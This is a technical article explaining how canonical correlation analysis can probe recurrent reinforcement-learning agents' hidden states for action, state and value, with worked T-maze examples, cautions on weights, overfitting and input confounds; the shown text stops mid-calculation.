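# Canonical correlation analysis of recurrent reinforcement-learning agents: finding action, state and value in the hidden state

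## Recurrent agents and what state, action and value mean

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for comparing two sets of measurements made on the same occasions. It finds a weighted sum of the variables in each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, CCA can be used to examine agents that have a memory. The first set of measurements is the activity of the agent's internal units at each moment of a recorded run. The second set records, at the same moments, the action the agent took, the state of its surroundings, and the reward it could still expect.

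Researchers have published the parts of such an analysis separately, on several kinds of agent, but apparently nobody has yet run all of them on a single agent. The terminology causes as much trouble as the statistics because "state", "action" and "value" can each mean several quantities. Two researchers who both report finding value in an agent's memory may have correlated that memory with different quantities.

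### The agent loop and the T-maze

An agent and its environment exchange signals in discrete time steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$; the environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to its next state. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, and the return from step $t$ onwards is

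$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An agent needs memory only under partial observability, when a single observation does not reveal the whole state. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) define partial observability as the case where earlier observations and actions would help predict the next observation and reward, beyond what the current ones provide. In their version of the game Battleship, the player learns only whether the last shot hit, so it must remember where all the earlier shots went.

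The standard small example is the T-maze from Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001). An agent starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a junction, and the goal is either north or south of the junction. The agent sees a cue to the goal's position only on the starting square, where the observation is 011 or 110. The observation is 101 in the rest of the corridor and 010 at the junction, wherever the goal is. The agent receives a reward of 4 for turning the correct way at the junction, and −0.1 for turning the wrong way or for standing still on the way there. An agent that has lost the cue can only guess at the junction, which gives an average reward of 1.95 for the turn.

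Giving the agent its last few observations helps only while the cue is among them. Bakker instead used a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers forward from step to step, and varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 squares. The network learned the task in all ten training runs at lengths up to 50, and less reliably in longer corridors.

### Inside an LSTM layer

Bakker's network was a long short-term memory, or LSTM, a design in which multiplicative gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A recent agent of this type serves well as a worked example. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained agents to watch a noisy cloud of moving dots and report whether it drifts left or right, with "wait" as a third action. A convolutional network boils the last four video frames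 down to 64 numbers. To these the agent adds two signals that mark whether the task is on, its own previous action and the previous reward. The result is the input $x_t$ to a layer of 128 LSTM units, which computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
q_t &= \sigma(W_{xq}x_t + W_{hq}h_{t-1} + b_q)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_{xg}x_t + W_{hg}h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
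c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= q_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The output gate is written $q_t$ instead of the usual $o_t$ because $o_t$ is the observation here. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each old memory value that is kept at each step, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate update $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $q_t$ sets how much of the stored value the cell outputs.

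Each step produces two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ holds information for longer, and the hidden state $h_t$ is a gated reading of $c_t$. Only $h_t$ goes to the output layers and into the gates at the next step.

The T-maze shows why the distinction between cell state and hidden state matters. In principle, one LSTM cell can solve it. On the starting square, the input gate opens and the cell state becomes +1 or −1, depending on the cue. Along the corridor, the input gate stays shut and the forget gate must stay very close to 1. About 61% of the stored value survives 50 steps if the forget gate is at 0.99, but only 8% if it is at 0.95. If the output gate also stays shut until the agent observes the junction, $h_t$ is close to zero along the corridor and jumps to +0.76 or −0.76 on the last square. Anyone who recorded only the hidden state would wrongly conclude that the agent had forgotten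 the cue and then recovered it. It is therefore safer to record both vectors for an LSTM. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler cell common in recent agents, has no separate cell state, so its hidden state is the whole memory.

### How policy and value read the hidden state

An actor-critic agent has two outputs. The actor gives the policy, and the critic estimates how much discounted reward is still to come. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely.

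In the dot-motion agent, the actor and critic share one LSTM layer. Its hidden state $h_t$ passes through another shared layer of 128 units and then into two heads of 64 units each. The actor's head outputs three numbers, which a softmax function turns into probabilities for left, wait and right, and the critic's head outputs one number, the value estimate. These intermediate layers are nonlinear, so the value estimate is a function of $h_t$ but need not be a weighted sum of its units. A method that finds only weighted sums can therefore miss some of the information the critic uses. Training minimises a single combined loss, so the critic's errors also change the 128 shared units that the actor uses.

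The alternative is to give the actor and critic separate recurrent layers. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) compared the two layouts on two simple tasks, using algorithms that learn from stored past experience. The shared version failed on both, probably because the critic's gradients outweighed the actor's. Sharing does not always fail, since the dot-motion agents learned their task with a shared layer and a different algorithm. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) also describes a shared design, which holds the critic's parameters fixed in the actor's loss.

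If the actor and critic have separate recurrent layers, the agent has two hidden states, and only the critic's has to support a value estimate. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared separate and shared networks in agents trained on the Procgen video games. Features from two consecutive steps carried 23% more information about the action taken between them in the separate actor than in the shared network, and 48% less in the separate critic. Information about returns rose by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic, so separation did not confine value information to the critic. These agents mapped single observations to features and had no LSTM.

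Some agents have no actor. Bakker's network produced a score for how good each action was, and the policy followed from these scores. In such an agent, action and value both come from the same outputs.

### Three words, eleven quantities

Suppose an agent has learned a T-maze with a 50-step corridor and is on square 20 in an episode whose goal lies north. It always takes its most probable action, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.98$, as Bakker used. The candidates for "state", "action" and "value" are then as follows.

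| Word | Quantity | On square 20 |
|---|---|---|
| State | Observation $o_t$ | 101, as on every corridor square |
| State | Environment state $s_t$ | Square 20, goal north |
| State | Belief $B_t$ | Probability 1 on "square 20, goal north" |
| Action | Previous action $a_{t-1}$ | East |
| Action | Action probabilities | Say 0.97 for east, 0.01 for each other move |
| Action | Action taken $a_t$ | East |
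| Action | Later action, 30 steps on | North |
| Value | Value $V(s_t)$ | 2.18 |
| Value | Value estimate | Whatever the critic outputs, ideally near 2.18 |
| Value | Realised return $G_t$ | 2.18 |
| Value | Value of one action | 2.18 for east, 2.10 for west |

The belief is the probability distribution over environment states given everything the agent has observed and done. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out how to compute it when the rules of the environment are known. For a maze with finitely many states,

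$$B_t(s') \;\propto\; O(o_t \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, B_{t-1}(s).$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities $T$ for the last action to the old belief. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely it was to produce the new observation, and rescaling makes the probabilities add to one. In the plain T-maze, the agent's history identifies one of 102 states (51 squares, two goal positions), so belief and environment state coincide. Lambrechts and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step, and there the belief spreads over several squares. The update uses the old belief, the last action and the new observation, which is the information a recurrent network has available. Experiments are needed to show whether trained hidden states come to resemble beliefs. Ni and colleagues use "hidden state" for the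 part of the environment that the agent cannot see, but here it always means the network's vector $h_t$.

"Action" can mean the agent's previous action, the one it takes now, or later ones. Many agents receive the previous action as input, so finding it in the hidden state may show only that the input arrived. If the agent samples its current action from its probabilities, the choice is partly random. When those probabilities are even, the hidden state can't be used to predict which action is sampled, however well the network represents its policy. Wispinski and colleagues sampled actions in training but took the most probable one in evaluation, which removes that randomness. Later actions are relevant to claims that an agent plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which studies a recurrent agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, starts from earlier findings that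 simple linear models can extract the agent's anticipated future moves from its activity.

The value of a state is the expected return under a given policy, and the realised return is one outcome. They agree in the table only because nothing in that example is random. At the junction, for an agent that guesses, the value is 1.95, while the realised return is always 4 or −0.1. The two are easily confused. For example, Garcin and colleagues describe one of their measures as information about state values, but compute it from the rewards actually collected to the end of the episode. The critic's training target in the dot-motion agent is a third quantity, a blend of observed rewards and the critic's own later estimates. A value conditioned on the full environment state may also depend on facts that the agent has never observed, in which case the critic cannot be expected to match it.

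In the T-maze, the value under the best policy depends only on the distance to the junction, not on which side the goal is on, and it rises from about 1.46 at the start to 4. A unit that counts steps and a unit that tracks value would therefore rise together in every successful episode, so recordings of successful episodes alone cannot distinguish them.

### Rollouts, data matrices and probes

The data come from rollouts, which are recorded runs of the trained agent with its weights frozen. Wispinski and colleagues ran 500 trials for each strength and direction of dot motion. Stacking the time steps of all runs gives a matrix $H$ with one row per step and one column per hidden unit. A second matrix, $Y$, has the same rows and one column per task variable. For example, 1,000 error-free episodes in the 50-step T-maze, run by an agent with 128 hidden units, would give $H$ 51,000 rows and 128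 columns. $Y$ might hold the square number, the side of the goal, the value estimate, the realised return and a column of zeros and ones for each of the four moves. A third matrix, $X$, holds the inputs and is used later to separate memory from current input.

Neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other, so 51,000 rows contain far less information than 51,000 independent samples would, and any split into fitting and test data should keep whole episodes together. Papers also index time differently. In the equations above, $h_t$ includes the observation $o_t$, whereas in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), $o_t$ first enters $h_{t+1}$. Hidden states with the same index are therefore one step apart in the two conventions, and confusing them can make a response to the current input look like memory.

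The simplest use of such data is a probe, a model fitted after training to predict a task variable from hidden activity. The dot-motion study used logistic regression to predict the agent's choice:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{128} \beta_i z_i(t)$$

where $z_i(t)$ is the standardised activity of LSTM unit $i$. Wispinski and colleagues fitted the weights only on the step at which the agent responded, with tenfold cross-validation, and then applied them to every other step. They read a large enough swing in the prediction before the response as a change of mind. That reading assumes that the same weighted sum of units stands for the choice early in the trial as at its end.

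A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probed the cell state of recurrent Sokoban agents, fitted comparison probes to the observation alone. Each probe of this kind has one target, whereas CCA takes all the columns of $Y$ together and finds which combinations of them correlate with which combinations of units.

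Recurrent agents are still used where observations are partial. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, still test on a T-maze, now with a corridor of 75, and include a GRU agent among their baselines. The networks are small. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, trained networks with about 0.9 to 1.4 million parameters. Their main result was that agents could still recall information over hundreds of steps, and came close to fully trained agents on most tasks, when the recurrent weights stayed at their random starting values and only the layers around them were trained. Task information in a hidden state is therefore not evidence that the recurrent layer learned to store it, so the controls should include an untrained network.

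## How canonical correlation analysis works

When Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936, he used it to study what schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic abilities have in common. A study had measured each child's speed and power in both subjects. Correlating each reading score with each arithmetic score gives four numbers and no clear answer, so he reduced each subject's scores to one weighted sum, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlated as strongly as possible. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026), he concluded that reading and arithmetic involve one common mental factor.

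For a recurrent agent, the hidden-state matrix $H$ replaces the reading scores and the task matrix $Y$ replaces the arithmetic scores. Both matrices have $N$ rows. A weight vector $w$ over the units gives the weighted sum $Hw$, and a weight vector $u$ over the task variables gives $Yu$. The weight vectors are the canonical directions, the sums are the canonical variates, and their correlation $\rho$ is the canonical correlation.

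### From covariances to canonical directions

The calculation starts by centring, which means subtracting from every column its own mean. After that, the covariances within and between the two sets are

$$C_{HH} = \tfrac{1}{N}H^\top H, \qquad C_{YY} = \tfrac{1}{N}Y^\top Y, \qquad C_{HY} = \tfrac{1}{N}H^\top Y,$$

and the quantity to maximise is

$$\rho = \frac{w^\top C_{HY}\, u}{\sqrt{w^\top C_{HH}\, w}\;\sqrt{u^\top C_{YY}\, u}}.$$

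Multiplying $w$ or $u$ by a positive constant leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so we can require both variates to have variance 1, which makes the denominator equal to 1.

The remaining difficulty is that hidden units differ in scale and correlate with one another. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) illustrates the problem of scale: if someone multiplies one coordinate by a million, a search for the largest raw covariance will probably shift its weight to that coordinate, although its relation to the other set is the same as before. Whitening solves this. The matrix $C_{HH}^{-1/2}$ rotates the activity onto its principal axes, divides each axis by its standard deviation and rotates back. The whitened activity $HC_{HH}^{-1/2}$ has variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between its columns. $Y$ gets the same treatment. If we write $w = C_{HH}^{-1/2}\varphi$ and $u = C_{YY}^{-1/2}\psi$,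 the two variance conditions say only that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ have length 1, and the correlation becomes

$$\rho = \varphi^\top M \psi, \qquad M = C_{HH}^{-1/2}\, C_{HY}\, C_{YY}^{-1/2}.$$

The singular value decomposition finishes the job. It factors any matrix as $M = \Phi D \Psi^\top$, where the columns of $\Phi$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the columns of $\Psi$ likewise, and $D$ is diagonal with non-negative entries in descending order. For vectors of length 1, $\varphi^\top M\psi$ can't exceed the first entry of $D$, and it reaches that value when $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the first columns of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$. So the canonical correlations are the diagonal entries of $D$, and undoing the whitening gives the directions:

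$$\rho_i = D_{ii}, \qquad w_i = C_{HH}^{-1/2}\varphi_i, \qquad u_i = C_{YY}^{-1/2}\psi_i.$$

The number of pairs equals the number of columns in the smaller set, provided no column is redundant. Each variate is uncorrelated with every other variate except its partner. The sign of a pair is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $w_i$ and $u_i$ leaves the correlation unchanged. If two canonical correlations are equal, the individual directions are also arbitrary, and only the plane they span is determined. This can easily happen in a trained agent with several correlations close to 1.

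Hotelling himself used Lagrange multipliers, which lead to an eigenvalue equation with the same solutions:

$$C_{HY}C_{YY}^{-1}C_{YH}\, w = \rho^2 C_{HH}\, w.$$

In *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods*, Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) apply both routes to a small artificial data set with 60 observations of two sets of variables. The first set has four random variables. The second has noisy copies of three of them, one with its sign reversed. CCA finds correlations of 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92, and the largest weights in each pair are on a variable and its noisy copy. The variable without a copy gets weights of at most about 0.1 in absolute value.

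Each centred column can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per row. The correlation between two columns is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. All the weighted sums of hidden units form a flat subspace, and so do all the weighted sums of task variables. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between these two subspaces.

The step from a correlation of 0.90 to one of 0.99 is bigger than it looks. Karakasis and Saad show that when the data are jointly Gaussian, each canonical pair separately adds $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$ bits to the mutual information between the two sets. A correlation of 0.71 adds half a bit, 0.90 adds 1.2 bits and 0.99 adds 2.8. These figures are only a rough guide for LSTM activity, which is bounded and often far from Gaussian.

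### One target, or one action at a time

If $Y$ has a single column $y$, the matrix $M$ is a single column too, and its length is the only canonical correlation. Writing $c$ for the covariances between the units and $y$, we get

$$\rho^2 = \frac{c^\top C_{HH}^{-1}\, c}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

This is the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression of $y$ on the hidden units, the share of the variance in $y$ that the fit accounts for. The direction $w$ is proportional to $C_{HH}^{-1}c$, the vector of regression coefficients. Running CCA on the value estimate alone is therefore the same as fitting a linear probe.

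Actions such as "east" are categories, so $Y$ represents them with one column of zeros and ones per action (one-hot coding). The columns add up to one in every row, so after centring, one of them is redundant and must be dropped before $C_{YY}$ can be inverted. With $K$ actions, CCA therefore finds at most $K-1$ pairs. The dot-motion agent has three actions (left, wait and right) and so has two pairs.

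Let $\pi_k$ be the fraction of steps on which the agent took action $k$, $\mu_k$ the average hidden state on those steps, and $\mu$ the overall average. The left-hand matrix in Hotelling's eigenvalue equation then works out to

$$C_{HY}C_{YY}^{-1}C_{YH} = B = \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top,$$

which measures how far apart the averages for the different actions lie. The total covariance $C_{HH}$ is the sum of $B$ and the covariance $S$ within actions. Substituting $B+S$ for $C_{HH}$ and rearranging gives

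$$B\,w = \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\, S\,w.$$

This is the equation of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding directions that separate groups widely relative to the scatter within each group. CCA with one-hot actions therefore finds the same directions. The logistic regression that Wispinski and colleagues used on the dot-motion agent also fits a linear boundary, but by a different criterion.

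The correlation depends heavily on which rows go into the analysis. Suppose a memory cell stores the cue as +1 or −1 throughout error-free episodes of the 50-step T-maze. The agent goes east on 50 of the 51 steps and turns north or south only on the last. Over all rows, the stored cue correlates with the contrast "north minus south" at only $\sqrt{1/51}$, or 0.14, because the contrast is zero along the whole corridor. Over the junction rows alone, the correlation is 1. A hidden unit that stays at zero until the junction and then takes the cue's value has a correlation of 1 in both analyses, so an analysis of all rows would rank it far above the memory cell.

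### What several targets add

With several columns in $Y$, CCA can find a combination of task variables that no single regression would pick out. Suppose one unit in the dot-motion agent carries the evidence for rightward motion minus the evidence for leftward motion, and the two kinds of evidence vary independently with equal variance. Predicting each quantity separately from the hidden state gives an $R^2$ of 0.5, which would suggest that the hidden state holds a noisy copy of each. CCA gives one pair with correlation 1, whose task weights are +1 and −1, and a second pair with correlation 0, because the hidden state contains the exact difference and nothing else about the two quantities.

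CCA also shows how many separate dimensions of a set of correlated targets are present in the hidden state. In the T-maze, the square number and the value under the best policy correlate at about 0.99. If an agent's hidden state tracks only the square number, regressions will give an $R^2$ of 1 for the square number and 0.98 for value, so high scores on both don't show that the agent represents them separately. CCA gives canonical correlations of 1 and 0 because only one dimension of the two targets is present. The second correlation depends entirely on the 2% of the variance in value that the square number does not explain linearly, so estimating it takes a lot of clean data.

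The columns of $Y$ also determine which nonlinear codes CCA can find. A unit whose activity peaks in the middle of the corridor and falls off evenly towards both ends has zero correlation with the square number, even though the square number completely determines its activity. If $Y$ instead has a column for each of the 51 squares, a weighted sum of those columns can reproduce any function of the square, so CCA finds the unit, but there are 50 more columns to fit.

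If all the columns go into $Y$ together, $u$ may be a mixture of, for example, the square number, the value estimate and the action "turn north". Such a variate has a high correlation but doesn't correspond to any single quantity. It often makes sense to run the analysis on blocks of columns first, such as the actions alone, and then on all the columns together to see how much the blocks overlap.

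### Weights do not locate a representation

A two-unit example shows why the units with the largest entries in a direction $w$ are not necessarily the ones that represent the variable.

Let $v$ be the variable of interest and $n$ some unrelated activity, independent of $v$, both with variance 1. Unit 1 carries $v+n$ and unit 2 carries only $n$. Unit 1 on its own correlates with $v$ at $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, and unit 2 correlates with it at 0. The covariances are

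$$C_{HH} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{HY} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{HH}^{-1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The target already has variance 1, so $M = C_{HH}^{-1/2}C_{HY} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,-1)^\top$. Its length is 1, so the canonical correlation is 1.0. Undoing the whitening gives $w = (1,-1)^\top$. This combination, unit 1 minus unit 2, equals $v$ exactly. Unit 2's activity is independent of $v$, but its weight is as large in magnitude as unit 1's because subtracting it cancels the noise in unit 1.

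Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain imaging in which one recording channel picks up a brain signal plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the distractor. In their second, more extreme example, two classes differ in their average on the first channel but not the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls such a channel a suppressor and notes that the problem also affects common methods for explaining machine-learning models.

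Haufe and colleagues separate two kinds of vector that people tend to confuse. An extraction filter describes how to combine the channels in order to recover a signal. An activation pattern describes how strongly, and with what sign, the signal appears in each channel. Decoding weights are filters. To convert a matrix of filters $W$ into patterns $A$, they multiply by the covariance of the data and by the inverse covariance of the recovered signals:

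$$A = C_{HH}\, W\, C_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

Canonical variates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so for CCA the last factor drops out and the pattern is $C_{HH}w$. In the two-unit example this gives $(1,0)^\top$, which correctly places $v$ in unit 1 only. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials*, a paper on brain-computer interfaces, applies the same conversion to canonical coefficients. Dividing a pattern entry by the unit's standard deviation gives the loading, which is a correlation. In the example the loadings are 0.71 and 0. Filters and patterns are proportional only when the channels are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of the units in a trained recurrent layer.

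With one target, a unit's loading is just its correlation with the target divided by $\rho$, so the multivariate analysis adds nothing to the ranking of units. A unit with zero loading can still matter. Without unit 2, the best linear readout's correlation with $v$ falls from 1.0 to 0.71, and a policy that needs $v$ might well depend on the subtraction. Loadings describe where a variable shows up in the activity, but finding out which units the agent relies on takes an intervention.

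### Invariance to linear maps

Replacing $h_t$ with $Gh_t$, for any invertible matrix $G$, doesn't change the canonical correlations, and the same is true for $Y$. Whitening removes the scaling and mixing that $G$ introduced, up to a rotation, and rotations don't change singular values. This invariance is useful for neural networks because the next layer begins by multiplying $h_t$ by a weight matrix, so it can compute much the same things from a variable whether the network stores it in one unit or spreads it over fifty.

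The same property means that CCA ignores how much of the activity a direction accounts for. Suppose that 127 units fluctuate with variance 1 for reasons unrelated to the task, and that the last unit carries $v$ scaled down to a thousandth. The canonical correlation with $v$ is 1.0, although that unit accounts for less than a hundred-millionth of the total variance. The next layer could multiply the unit by a thousand and use it. It could equally well ignore it, and CCA gives the same result in both cases. For this reason it is useful to report, next to each correlation, the share of variance that goes with the variate,

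$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(h_i, Hw)^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(h_i)},$$

which is one third in the two-unit example.

Related methods whiten less. Reduced-rank regression, as described in *Two-Manifold Problems* (2011), whitens only the predictor variables. Partial least squares whitens neither set and maximises covariance, so it favours directions with large variance. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) documented a resulting problem in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*. In small samples, the weights lean towards the first principal component of the data, the axis of largest variance, so they look similar from one sample to the next while still being wrong.

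### How much correlation pure noise produces

CCA picks the best of all possible weighted sums, and with enough units some weighted sum will fit anything. The geometrical picture gives the size of the effect. With 1,000 independent samples, centred columns are arrows in a space of 999 dimensions. The weighted sums of 256 units fill a 256-dimensional subspace of it. A target made of pure noise points in a random direction, and the expected share of its squared length that falls inside the subspace is

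$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{256}{999} \approx 0.26,$$

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The hidden units have nothing to do with the target, and the analysis still returns a number that would look respectable in a results table. If $Y$ has ten columns of noise instead of one, CCA can choose among combinations of them as well, and the first canonical correlation rises to nearly 0.6. With 51,000 independent samples and one noise target, the expected correlation would be only about 0.07, though 51,000 rows of a rollout are worth far fewer.

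*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* tried to replicate an earlier study by Drysdale and colleagues, which related brain connectivity to the symptoms of depression, by following its published pipeline. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98. Neither was statistically significant in a permutation test, which compares the result with those from shuffled data, and both dropped to about zero in cross-validation. The pipeline had about 1.3 subjects per variable. It had also selected 150 connectivity measures from about 30,000 based on their correlation with the symptoms in the same data set.

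Helmer and colleagues studied the problem by simulating data in which they knew the true association. They measured sample size in samples per feature, counting the columns of both sets as features. For a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature to reach 90% power and keep the errors in the correlation, weights, variates and loadings to 10% or less. Stronger associations need fewer samples. Typical studies in their field had about five per feature. They also collected 100 published analyses from 31 papers and found that the number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations with an $R^2$ of 0.83. The published correlations therefore largely reflected how many samples each team had per feature.

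For an agent with 128 hidden units and eight task columns, 50 samples per feature comes to 6,800 independent samples. Neuroscientists can seldom get that many subjects, but anyone with a trained agent and a simulator can run more episodes overnight. Overfitting should therefore be avoidable in a CCA of an artificial agent, unless the agent is very wide or its episodes take a lot of compute to run.

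In the simulations, CCA loadings needed about as many samples as the weights to become stable, and in small samples they resembled the dominant principal components. So although converting weights into loadings corrects the mistake about unit 2, it doesn't make up for too small a sample.

### Reducing dimensions, ridge and held-out data

Analysts usually reduce the number of directions before running CCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the activity onto its axes of largest variance, and CCA then works on the first 20 or 50 components instead of all the units. This lowers the number of samples needed and removes directions with almost no variance. But PCA doesn't use $Y$, so it may discard the directions that correlate with it. In the two-unit example, the first component accounts for 87% of the variance, and most of that is noise. Keeping only this component cuts the correlation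 with $v$ from 1.0 to 0.53, which is worse than using unit 1 alone.

Ridge regularisation is a gentler method that adds a constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of $C_{HH}$ before inverting it, which penalises weight on low-variance directions. According to Uurtio and colleagues, Vinod proposed this for CCA in 1976, for data sets with too few observations to invert the covariance matrix. In the two-unit example, the ridge weights are proportional to $(1+\lambda, -1)$, so increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the second unit's weight relative to the first's.

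| Readout | Weights on units 1 and 2 | Correlation with $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| Ridge CCA, $\lambda = 1$ | 2, −1 | 0.89 |
| Unit 1 alone | 1, 0 | 0.71 |
| First principal component | 0.85, 0.53 | 0.53 |

The singular value from a ridge analysis is no longer a correlation, so the correlation has to be computed from the variates. For $\lambda = 1$, the singular value here is 0.63, while the variates correlate at 0.89. Using either PCA or ridge also removes the invariance to linear maps, so standardising the units beforehand can change the result considerably, whereas it has no effect on the correlations in plain CCA.

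Both methods still need to be tested on data not used in the fit. This means applying the fitted weights $w$ and $u$ unchanged to new episodes and correlating the resulting variates. For the noise target above, the expected correlation is zero. In an artificial example from Uurtio and colleagues, with 60 observations and strong relations between the seven variables, all three pairs of variates reached a correlation of 0.98 on 40 new observations. Helmer and colleagues found that cross-validated correlations fall below the true value by about as much as in-sample correlations exceed it. Reporting both therefore roughly locates the true value, and a wide gap between them means that there are too few data.

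Every choice that uses $Y$ has to be made on the fitting data alone, including any selection of units, which the depression pipeline got wrong, and the choice of $\lambda$. Uurtio and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by repeated cross-validation. They split the data into folds, fit on all but one, correlate the variates on the fold left out, and keep the value of $\lambda$ with the highest average correlation. That average is biased slightly upward because it was selected for being the highest, so the final correlation should be computed on episodes that were not used in the search.

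### Comparing two networks

In machine learning, "CCA" often refers to a different use of the method. SVCCA, introduced in 2017, compares the activity of two layers, or two whole networks, on the same inputs, without any task variables. It first reduces the dimensions of each layer's activity with a singular value decomposition, much like the PCA step above. It then runs CCA between the layers and averages the canonical correlations to score their similarity.

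Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected that the plain average treats every direction as equally important. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found many canonical correlations still changing long after performance had levelled off. Those directions were apparently noise that the network did not need. Their projection-weighted CCA replaces the average with a weighted one. The weight of the $i$-th canonical variate is proportional to

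$$\sum_j |\langle z_j, g_i\rangle|,$$

where $g_i$ is the variate in the first network and $z_j$ is the activity of its $j$-th unit. The terms are the entries of an activation pattern in Haufe's sense, so the score gives more weight to variates that account for more of the activity. With this score, Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on correct labels ended up more alike than classifiers that had memorised random labels.

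These scores have weaknesses that follow from the mathematics above. Karakasis and Saad warn that a high correlation shows only that the chosen transformations of two data sets agree, and that flexible transformations can create this agreement. Linear weights are flexible enough to do so if the layers are wide. For example, two unrelated layers of 600 units each, recorded on 1,000 inputs, span 600-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space. The subspaces must overlap in at least 201 dimensions, so at least 201 canonical correlations equal exactly 1. Even two unrelated agents with 128 units each have a root-mean-square canonical correlation of about 0.36 on 1,000 independent steps. Pruning reduces the problem but makes the score depend on how many directions the analyst keeps. Projection weighting makes the score depend on the scale of the units again. It also takes its weights from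 only one of the two networks, so swapping the networks can change the score.

Two agents trained from different random starting weights may score 0.9 because both keep track of the cue or because both count steps. Only an analysis with named columns in $Y$ can distinguish the two cases.

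## Removing what the current input explains

The recurrent layer receives the input $x_t$ at every step, and the hidden state $h_t$ partly copies it. A task variable that the agent can currently see will therefore usually correlate with $h_t$ even if the agent has no memory, so a correlation alone does not show that the agent remembers the variable.

Suppose we change the 50-step T-maze so that a sign showing the goal's side, +1 for north and −1 for south, stays visible on the first 25 of the 51 squares. A hidden unit copies the sign and drops to 0 when the sign is out of sight. Over all rows, this unit correlates with the goal's side at $\sqrt{25/51}$, or 0.70, although it stores nothing. A memory cell that holds the side throughout correlates at 1. To separate the two, we can regress each unit and the goal's side on the sign and subtract the predictions. This leaves 0 everywhere for the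 copying unit. The memory cell keeps its value on the 26 squares without a sign, where it still matches the goal's side exactly.

Researchers use "orthogonalising" for this subtraction and for two other operations. The first is to subtract the input's prediction from only one of the two data sets. The second is to leave the data unchanged and look for directions in activity space perpendicular to those in which the input acts. The three operations can give completely different results for the same agent.

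### One unit, one target, one input

With a single hidden unit $h$, target $y$ and input $x$, the correlation that remains after subtracting the input from both sides is the partial correlation. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) gives the standard formula:

$$\rho_{hy|x} = \frac{r_{hy} - r_{hx}\,r_{xy}}{\sqrt{1-r_{hx}^2}\;\sqrt{1-r_{xy}^2}}.$$

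The product $r_{hx}r_{xy}$ is the correlation that $h$ and $y$ would have if the input were their only linear connection. The denominator rescales the remaining difference, because $h$ and $y$ both have less variance once the part that the input explains linearly is removed.

Take a unit that correlates with the target at 0.60 and with the input at 0.80, while target and input correlate at 0.75. Then

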